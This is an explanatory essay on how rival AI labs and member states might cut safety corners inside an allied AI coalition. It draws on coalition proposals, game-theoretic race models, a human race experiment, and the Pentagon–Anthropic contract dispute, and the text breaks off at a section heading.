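# Safety Corner-Cutting by Rival Labs and Member States Inside an Allied AI Coalition

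## What an allied AI coalition is, and where competition survives in it

An allied AI coalition is a group of friendly states, mostly democracies, that develop frontier AI together or under common rules. It includes the labs based in those states. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train on very large numbers of specialised chips. Governments have so far built only parts of such a coalition. By late 2024, for instance, the American and British AI safety institutes were jointly testing unreleased models from three leading companies, as Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues reported in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024).

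The adversary is the state or bloc outside the coalition that its members fear will reach advanced AI first. In current debate that is usually China. A policy paper by Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival and argues that democracies must lead. The fear depends on how large an advantage members think a lead would give. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

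Allies who share that fear still compete with one another. Labs want contracts, customers and investors, and governments want jobs, sites and companies of their own. How much of this competition survives depends on how the founders design the coalition.

### Three forms of coalition

The most centralised form is a single joint project, in which states pool money, chips and researchers, and nobody else in the coalition trains frontier models. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, gives the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as the usual comparisons. Rivalry between companies mostly disappears in a joint project, but rivalry between teams probably continues. Zelikow and colleagues expect chips and top researchers to stay scarce, so the project would have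 to ration both. The team whose model is ready first would have a better claim to the next large training run, which gives team leaders a reason to rush their own safety checks. Governments would also compete over who hosts the data centres and who appoints the director.

A second form keeps the joint project but hires private labs to build the AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a detailed version, which he presents as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global communications satellite system.

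The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it likelier that China will join later, so even the adversary has an open invitation. Equity in the project goes to four groups:

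| Holder | Share | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders, together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half split equally by country, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries, companies and individuals; only countries vote |

A country is in good standing if it does not train its own frontier AI without permission and does not attack the project's members. Countries that refuse these terms lose all AI-related trade with those members.

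Votes follow equity, so the United States can carry any ordinary decision alone. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so any four founders can block one. The draft treaty at the end of the same note has only the vote-share rule. Under that rule, the eight smaller founders, who hold 15%, would need more than 18 further percentage points from other countries to block a major decision. If companies bought all of the 23% on offer as non-voting equity, and only voting equity counted towards the two-thirds, the United States would hold 52 of 77 parts, just over two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone.

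In the draft treaty, major decisions include which lab gets the contract, when to deploy a model, and how to enforce the members' obligations. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this arrangement gives allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. The project's safety policy needs a supermajority, but carrying it out (how long a test runs, how many people check the results) presumably falls under ordinary management, where the United States has the majority. Enforcement is a major decision, so it also needs a supermajority, which cannot form without the United States. Washington could therefore veto a penalty for an American contractor that skimped on its tests.

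Members also agree to stop frontier training outside the project. This ban is meant to give the project at least a temporary monopoly, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments. MacAskill thinks that even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable. The draft treaty still lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate AI research. Members need no approval for training below that threshold. Labs could therefore go on competing for ordinary customers while they compete for the project's favour.

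That favour would be worth a great deal, because the project hires "one or more companies" and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Its members may also later vote to give a company the right to commercialise the results. If the project hires one lab, labs compete before the contract is awarded and again at any renewal. If it hires several, they compete with each other for the next tranche of work. Very large companies can also buy equity in the project, so a lab's parent company could own part of the project the lab is bidding to work for.

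Governments also compete in this form of coalition. The original Intelsat awarded members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only where their firms' price and quality were competitive. MacAskill's draft divides profits by investment and puts half of the computing power on American soil and half on the other founders' territory, but it has no comparable rule for contracts. It also calls for a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought recounts that Intelsat's temporary terms gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, and the permanent ones capped its share at 40%. Members who expect a similar renegotiation have reason to want strong companies of their own by then.

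In the third form, labs keep building separate systems without a joint project, and the allied governments agree on the rules. Amodei proposes a coalition in which sovereign states share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and make their safety rules compatible. His later three-step plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adds common safety standards for labs in democratic countries. California's SB 53 gives an idea of what such rules might look like. Under this law, frontier companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes such laws as a way to produce evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain.

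Labs inside the coalition still compete almost as much as before. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), describes a few unencumbered companies in "an outright race" for market share and investors' money. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei agrees that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but believes that a "race to the top", in which careful labs attract better staff and push others to match them, is a powerful counterweight. The admission deserves more weight than the reassurance because Amodei runs one of the competing companies, the one Karpf thinks is winning.

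Some of this competition is intentional. Zelikow and colleagues, who want an allied defence effort that relies on private labs, see a compelling public interest in keeping those labs competitive. They expect companies to outbid one another for talent and national leaders to put their own countries first. They warn that companies should not use state backing to gain an unfair advantage. They add that a government that depends on private labs acquires an interest in the labs' profits. That government may also have to decide whether a profitable model is safe to release.

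### What counts as corner-cutting

Corner-cutting means doing less safety work than promised, or than the members would jointly choose, to gain speed or advantage. The promise may be in a treaty, a contract or a lab's own published policy. Safety work covers testing a system, securing it against theft, and delaying or withholding it when test results are bad.

The definition measures a lab against two standards: its own promises, and the practices every member would vote for if the vote bound all of them equally. The second is needed because a lab that writes its own safety practices can promise little, keep its word, and still do less than members would vote for. Nobody observes that vote, however, so accusations based on a written promise are much easier to settle. Motive also matters, so a lab that misses a promised test because its equipment failed has broken a promise but has not cut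 a corner.

Corner-cutting differs from honest disagreement about safety standards. Experts differ widely on how much testing a given model needs, and a lab may sincerely think the common standard is too high. Such a lab would argue openly for a lower standard for everyone, whereas a lab that is cutting corners would be glad to see its rivals held to the full one. But sincere doubt does not release a lab from a standard it promised to meet. The lab can ask the others to change the rule, but it is cutting corners if it quietly does less in order to ship sooner.

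Free-riding on allies' spending is also separate from corner-cutting. A government may let its allies pay for safety research and testing institutes, which economists study as a burden-sharing problem, and still ensure that every system built in its territory gets the full set of tests. The two overlap only when a member withholds a promised contribution to get ahead.

Leaving the coalition openly is not corner-cutting either. Under MacAskill's plan, leaders of all the founding states hold kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States seizes them once AGI exists. Kill switches are a reasonable safeguard against a seizure but do little about a test cut to half its planned length. Corner-cutting is harder to deal with because the member stays in, keeps the benefits and appears to comply. A threat made before joining also falls outside the definition. Forethought suggests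 that other democracies could push Washington into a joint project by threatening to "cut corners and race faster" on their own. That would be dangerous, but it would not break a promise to the coalition, which would not exist yet.

Two disputes about OpenAI show how the definition applies to borderline cases. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days for a newer model, o3. People involved said the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to a summary by The Decoder. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still evaluated its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, Outsource Accelerator reported. If that is right, the shorter schedule was not corner-cutting, because OpenAI had promised to run tests, not to spend a set time on them. Steven Adler,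 a former safety researcher at the company, made the more serious charge that it was skipping fine-tuning tests on its most advanced models. In these tests, evaluators retrain a model for a harmful purpose to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI had earlier committed to specialised misuse tests of this sort. If it dropped them to keep up with competitors, it cut a corner, even if its automated tools were good.

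The other dispute is about what a safety promise means. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed that threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company also called the wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The timing looks bad but does not prove a motive, so the case remains open. It does suggest that vague promises are a weak protection inside a coalition, because a lab under pressure can choose the less demanding reading and believe it.

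### Why a member might do it, and what an adversary changes

A lab can cut corners while sincerely wanting everyone to be careful. Suppose two labs are competing for the same contract. Both would rather that both test fully than that neither does, since a serious failure would hurt them both. But if its rival tests fully, a lab wins the contract by skimping, and if its rival skimps, it loses the contract unless it skimps too. So both skimp, and both end up worse off than if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that expected to lose more from its own failure than the contract was worth would test fully whatever its rival did.

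Much of safety is also a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, including those who contributed nothing, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Avoiding a catastrophe is an example. A lab that delays a risky model bears all the losses from the delay but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to delay. A lab will still fix faults that make its product unreliable, because customers would otherwise leave. The temptation to cut corners should be strongest where safety work mainly protects other people.

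So far we have considered two labs without an outside adversary. An adversary gives them something to lose together, which might make them more careful with each other's safety. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was a large part of why the United States shared a satellite system that it had the technology and money to build alone. But an adversary also gives the labs more to lose from every month spent on testing. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level at every stage, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on. He was talking about countries, but a lab inside the coalition could use the same argument to excuse skipping a test it had promised to run. Does a shared adversary make coalition members more likely to keep their safety promises to one another, or less?

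## When cutting corners pays: models and experiments on AI races

An adversary can only strengthen or weaken a temptation to cut corners on safety that already exists, so this section first looks at the competitors on their own. Several groups of researchers have built simple mathematical models of an AI race to study when a competitor gains by doing less safety work, and one group has also paid people to play the race as a game.

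### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

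Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when enmity is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, which both teams know, and an enmity of 0.5. If the stronger team picks a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.1. The weaker team can beat that score by setting its own safety just below 0.4, which gives it almost a 40% chance of success, worth almost 0.4. If it doesn't, the stronger team has a 60% chance of success, which is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the weaker team. So the weaker team undercuts, and the stronger team has to cut its own safety in response.

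The undercutting stops when the stronger team reaches 0.4. To win now, the weaker team would have to go just below 0.2, and it can get 0.2 by conceding (0.4 × 0.5). The stronger team therefore wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If the weaker team could have made a binding promise not to undercut, the stronger team could have been completely safe. The stronger team would then have got 1 instead of 0.4, and the weaker team 0.5 instead of 0.2.

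When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at enmity 1, 60% at enmity 0.5 and zero at enmity 0.2. The ceiling µ determines how large leads tend to be. When µ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and the teams take no precautions.

### More rivals, more enmity, more information

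The example fixed the two capabilities. Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, with µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
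| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does make it more dangerous, but can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

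Later models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

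*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can persist. Merging a coalition's five labs into two should therefore help in the 2026 model but would make matters worse in Polborn's earlier one, where only a merger into a single project would remove the danger. The 2026 model seems closer to a coalition whose labs draw on one limited supply of chips, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat reducing the number of labs as a safety policy in itself.

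The most surprising pattern in the table is that the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now constantly measure their released models against one another, so they are closer to the right-hand column, except for what they keep in-house.

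But the danger of information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, so that it can use what it learns about its rival only to undercut. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit, watch each other, and can speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and the firms can hold each other to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible.

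Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research. Their formula implies that both firms would do better by keeping pace if racing carried a chance of disaster equivalent to more than about 5% a year. They might still race, since each may expect the other to.

Secrecy does harm in this model because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which gives it more reason to break ranks. Labs in a coalition compete for years and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's account is the better guide for them. But the effect of any particular disclosure is hard to predict. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up, which lowers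 the risk.

### Allies who hardly mind losing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and mention unequal enmity only as a possible refinement. Unequal enmity matters a great deal inside a coalition, since the United States would presumably mind a British success much less than a Chinese one.

In the two-team race, the leader's safety depends on how much the runner-up would mind the leader winning, because the runner-up decides whether to undercut. If the runner-up is an ally with an enmity of 0.2, and no competitor more hostile than that is close behind, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader to be completely safe. A fully hostile runner-up at the same distance would reduce the leader's safety to 0.2. In the model, friendship between allies could therefore eliminate corner-cutting.

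The leader's own goodwill helps less. A leader that would be happy to see its rival win still has to cut its safety, because easing off slightly would let a team taking even greater risks win. It would do better to leave the race altogether. If the leader's enmity is 0.2 and its rival is fully hostile, winning with a safety level of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to the leader, while dropping out so that the rival can take its time and be completely safe is worth 0.8.

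OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2018. It pledged to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, cites the pledge. The wording leaves open who decides whether a rival fits the description, so a company under pressure could easily conclude that its rival does not.

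Low enmity also reduces the risk much less when labs keep their progress secret. In the table, two teams with an enmity of only 0.1 still face a 39% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability. The weakest possible team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by being reckless. A slightly stronger team would rather win with its own somewhat safer AI than lose to a reckless one, so it cuts its safety nearly as far, and the same reasoning applies to each stronger team in turn. A team with a capability of 0.5 ends up with a safety level of about 0.45. If it chose 0.55, it would lose even to the weakest team. Friendly labs could behave the same way in reality, each rushing because it believes the others are less careful.

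Low enmity between allied states probably does not carry over to their companies by itself. Enmity in the model measures what a competitor loses when someone else succeeds, and for a company much of that is money. If two labs in allied countries, or in the same city, compete for a market that only one can win, and the loser goes bankrupt, its shareholders may lose as much as they would in an accident that destroyed the company. A lab run purely for those shareholders would have an enmity close to 1, regardless of its rival's nationality.

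Several things reduce enmity between labs. A lab's owners and managers would rather lose money than die, and many of its employees care about how their work affects others. Second place may also be quite profitable. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes overtake it, and that AI development may have no finish line. Contracts could lower enmity too, for instance by giving every lab a share in the winner's profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* discusses a related idea, in which firms commit in advance to giving away part of any enormous profits, so that winning is worth less to them. Without such an arrangement, companies within a coalition of friendly governments could still have a great deal to fear from one another.

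### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. In each round, a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe play has a small cost and moves the team forward at speed 1, while unsafe play avoids that cost and moves it at a faster speed, s. The teams share some market income each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that always plays unsafe risks a setback that wipes out its earnings, and a team that plays unsafe half of the time runs half that risk. There is also a chance in each round that others discover a team's unsafe play, and if they do, the team earns nothing from that round.

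The game is evolutionary. Players from a population race in pairs, each following a simple rule, and they tend to copy rules that earn others more rather than calculate their best move. Han and colleagues allow three rules: always play safe, always play unsafe, or start safe and then copy the rival's last move, which they call conditionally safe.

Suppose that unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, that the prize of 100 is much larger than the income from single rounds, and that constant unsafe play carries a 60% risk of a setback. In the time a safe race takes, two safe teams earn an average of 50 each. Two unsafe teams earn 1.5 times as fast but keep the money only 40% of the time, so they average 30 each. An unsafe team racing a safe one averages 60, and the safe team gets nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and two unsafe teams together earn 40 less than two safe ones.

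In short races like this, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones when the setback risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% at a speed of 1.5. But safe play takes over in the population only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between 33% and 78% the dilemma zone, in which competitors drift into unsafe play that leaves them all worse off. The prospects for safe play are better in the upper part of the zone, above 67%, because an unsafe team facing a safe one earns less than the 50 it would get by playing safe. A team in that range would therefore cut corners only if it doubted that its rival would play safe.

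Neither formula includes the chance of being caught, because a team caught playing unsafe loses only one round's income, which is negligible compared with the prize. Han and colleagues got the same result for short races even when a caught team also lost its income from all later rounds. But detection deters unsafe play in very long races, where ordinary income matters more than the prize. Inspections in a coalition will therefore do little if a lab that fails one loses only some routine sales and can still win the main contract.

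Adding teams widens the dilemma zone, because a bigger group is more likely to include one that always plays unsafe and wins. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe play became much less common in networks where a few players have far more rivals than the rest. This is limited reassurance, because a handful of frontier labs that all compete with one another looks more like the original set-up.

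The model is a poor guide to how much risk society should accept. Han and colleagues find that unsafe play is best for all the competitors when the risk of a setback is below 33%. They also tested a version in which the competitors share the damage from a setback, and the zones for short races stayed the same. Neither version counts the damage to people outside the race, who would make up most of the victims of a serious AI disaster.

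### What people did when they played

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned the game into an online experiment. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Participants raced in pairs, each playing a company. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, the players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 units each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 units and the safe one 0.6.

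A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, or both players took half if they were level. Winners, but not losers, could then lose everything they had earned in the race to a setback. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

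The next table compares the average earnings from fixed strategies with the rate of unsafe choices from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

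At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always played unsafe would earn about a ninth of what two safe players would. People still played unsafe more than half of the time, perhaps partly because a single unsafe move paid so well. In a nine-round race at that maximum risk, one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk. Against a rival who always plays safe, it wins the race by half a step and raises average earnings from about 59 to 99. A small lapse can therefore be very tempting in a close race for a single large prize, even if repeated lapses would be ruinous.

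Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. They later added the 10% group to test a revised model, and that group did play unsafe more often. But the comparison is shaky because the groups played on different dates and had different make-ups: 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for such differences.

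The rival's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis, an unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned to use, which allows for some pairs being riskier throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The evidence is weaker still for the claim in the paper's title that falling behind drives unsafe play. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often when both players had just played safe, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The researchers did not plan any of these particular tests in advance, so the patterns are better treated as leads for the next experiment.

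To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model with the three strategies from the earlier game and a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. When players nearly always copy whichever strategy earns more, constant unsafe play wins out at a maximum risk of 10%, and the fourth strategy wins out at 60%. At 90%, players start safe and then copy the rival's last move, and unsafe play almost disappears.

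Real players were much less consistent. The model fits their behavior best when copying is close to random. At that setting, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 units more adopts it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. With that much noise, the model reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups. The fit rests on only three averages, so it is not strong support for the theory.

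These results may not apply to firms. The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds, without a board, a safety team or a reputation to protect. They saw every choice their rival made, whereas labs can hide a shortened test. The risk fell only on winners, and in the model conditional safety does so well at 90% because a player who stays half a step behind an unsafe rival avoids the setback. Coming second would not protect anyone from a real catastrophe. The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every participant had a rival and none developed the technology alone for comparison.

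The experiment shows that a large private risk is not enough to make people careful when a rival might overtake them, and it suggests that unsafe play may be contagious. It provides little evidence about how often a company would behave this way, or about races with more than two competitors. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar game with up to five AI models in each race. The models behaved very differently from one another, and the rate of unsafe play neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of players. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so the results may reveal more about AI models than about races.

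### When being careful pays

Many industries reward speed without a collapse in safety. Drug companies compete to reach the market first, but they still run long trials. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which together make a company pay for much of the harm its products cause. Customers avoid products they distrust, injured people sue, and a scandal hurts sales of the company's other products. Under these pressures, an AI lab may even gain by competing to look the most careful.

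These rewards depend on conditions that Askell and colleagues doubted AI would meet. Customers have to be able to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which is difficult even for the people who build them. The harm has to fall on customers, or the company has to compensate the outsiders it hurts. The damage has to be small enough for the company or its insurer to pay, because a firm that can lose only what it owns has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. And progress has to be slow enough for customers, courts and regulators to react before the next system arrives.

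Askell and colleagues also describe when a company will cooperate, meaning that it invests properly in safety, expecting others to do so too. This depends on how much it trusts its rival and what it would earn in each of the four combinations of careful and careless behaviour. In Han's game, at a setback risk of 70%, two safe teams earn 50 each and two unsafe teams earn 22.5 each, while an unsafe team earns 45 against a safe one, which gets nothing. A team should then play safe only if it is more than 82% sure that its rival will. If lawsuits and lost customers reduce an unsafe team's payoff by an average of 10 units, that threshold drops to about 45%. A penalty worth a tenth of the prize would therefore be enough to make two wary competitors careful, provided that it reliably follows unsafe behaviour.

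A coalition might meet some of these conditions better than an ordinary market does. A government that buys frontier AI can demand test results that no consumer would see, and it can refuse to buy if they are bad, although it may also want the system quickly.

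## Rival labs, government contracts and promises that depend on competitors

A government that buys frontier AI can make labs more careful or less careful, depending on what it pays for. In a coalition, the buyer might be a single defence ministry or joint project that only a handful of labs can supply. Those labs also watch one another, and several have safety policies whose requirements depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced both pressures in the last week of February 2026. It withdrew a promise to pause on its own, partly because its competitors might not pause, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer because it would not change its terms of use.

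### One buyer, several suppliers

Suppose two evenly matched labs bid for a $100 million contract, and skipping a long safety test raises a lab's chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. If the first-place lab gets the whole contract, skipping the test is worth $20 million on average. If first place gets $60 million and second place gets $40 million, skipping the test is worth only $4 million. A lab that expected skipping the test to cost it $10 million in later failures would therefore run the test only if the buyer split the contract.

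Splitting the award therefore makes haste less rewarding, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace. That helps when a lab does careless work, but it also means that when a lab refuses something on safety grounds, the buyer can move the work to a competitor that agrees. A sole supplier could maintain its refusal for longer.

Payment schedules can also encourage labs to cut testing short. A buyer can easily see whether a model arrived by 1 June, but not how thoroughly the lab tested it. If the contract pays a bonus for meeting that date, a lab with three weeks of tests left on 20 May has a reason to shorten them. The buyer could pay for a passed test instead, but that would help only if someone other than the lab ran the test.

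### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon initially split its contracts among OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures Major Deal with Pentagon as Trump, Hegseth Condemn Anthropic*. Techyes reported that Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million and covered classified material.

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

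On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours OpenAI had signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for all lawful purposes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees that afternoon that an agreement was emerging. By May, xAI had also agreed to lawful use of its models, Google had reportedly done the same, and Nvidia and the start-up Reflection had new contracts, according to Techyes.

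OpenAI disputes that it undercut Anthropic. Its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated systems that track behaviour, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that these limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were because the models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, OpenAI's own safety systems stay on, and its security-cleared staff remain involved. OpenAI also asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic.

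The government ended the contract, and on 3 March Hegseth also formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the government's treatment of Anthropic "attempted corporate murder", Bloomberg Government reported.

Both sides say their position is the safer one. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth argues that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation and cause the operation to fail. He and Trump also accused the company of endangering American lives through ideological posturing.

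Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and courts have ruled differently on the resulting designations. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one supply chain risk designation, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejecting the claim of retaliation.

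On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government. Unless a higher court changes one of the two decisions, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the wider ban stays blocked.

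The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model. The Pentagon did not ask for shorter tests or weaker security, so none of this shows a lab cutting corners. It is also unclear whether OpenAI accepted less protection than Anthropic wanted, because two contracts can forbid the same uses and still differ in who decides whether a particular use is forbidden.

The dispute shows that refusing a government can be expensive. Anthropic says the designation lost it billions of dollars in business. It has told the appeals court that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Lab executives will remember this case if a government later asks them to hurry a model through its tests. The Pentagon could be tough because other labs were willing to take over the work, although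 the 180 days it allowed for removing Claude suggest that switching was not easy.

Anthropic had other customers when it refused. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the refusal, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which cites Axios. Its shares began trading in November. A contractor lab in a joint project might have no such alternatives, which would make refusing much harder. Under MacAskill's plan, a lab that lost the project's contract would need the project's permission to train a frontier model for anyone else.

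OpenAI's request for equal terms suggests a partial remedy, because no lab can win work by offering looser terms if every lab gets the same ones. But equal terms make the coalition safer only if they are strict, and in this case the buyer itself was pushing for looser terms.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

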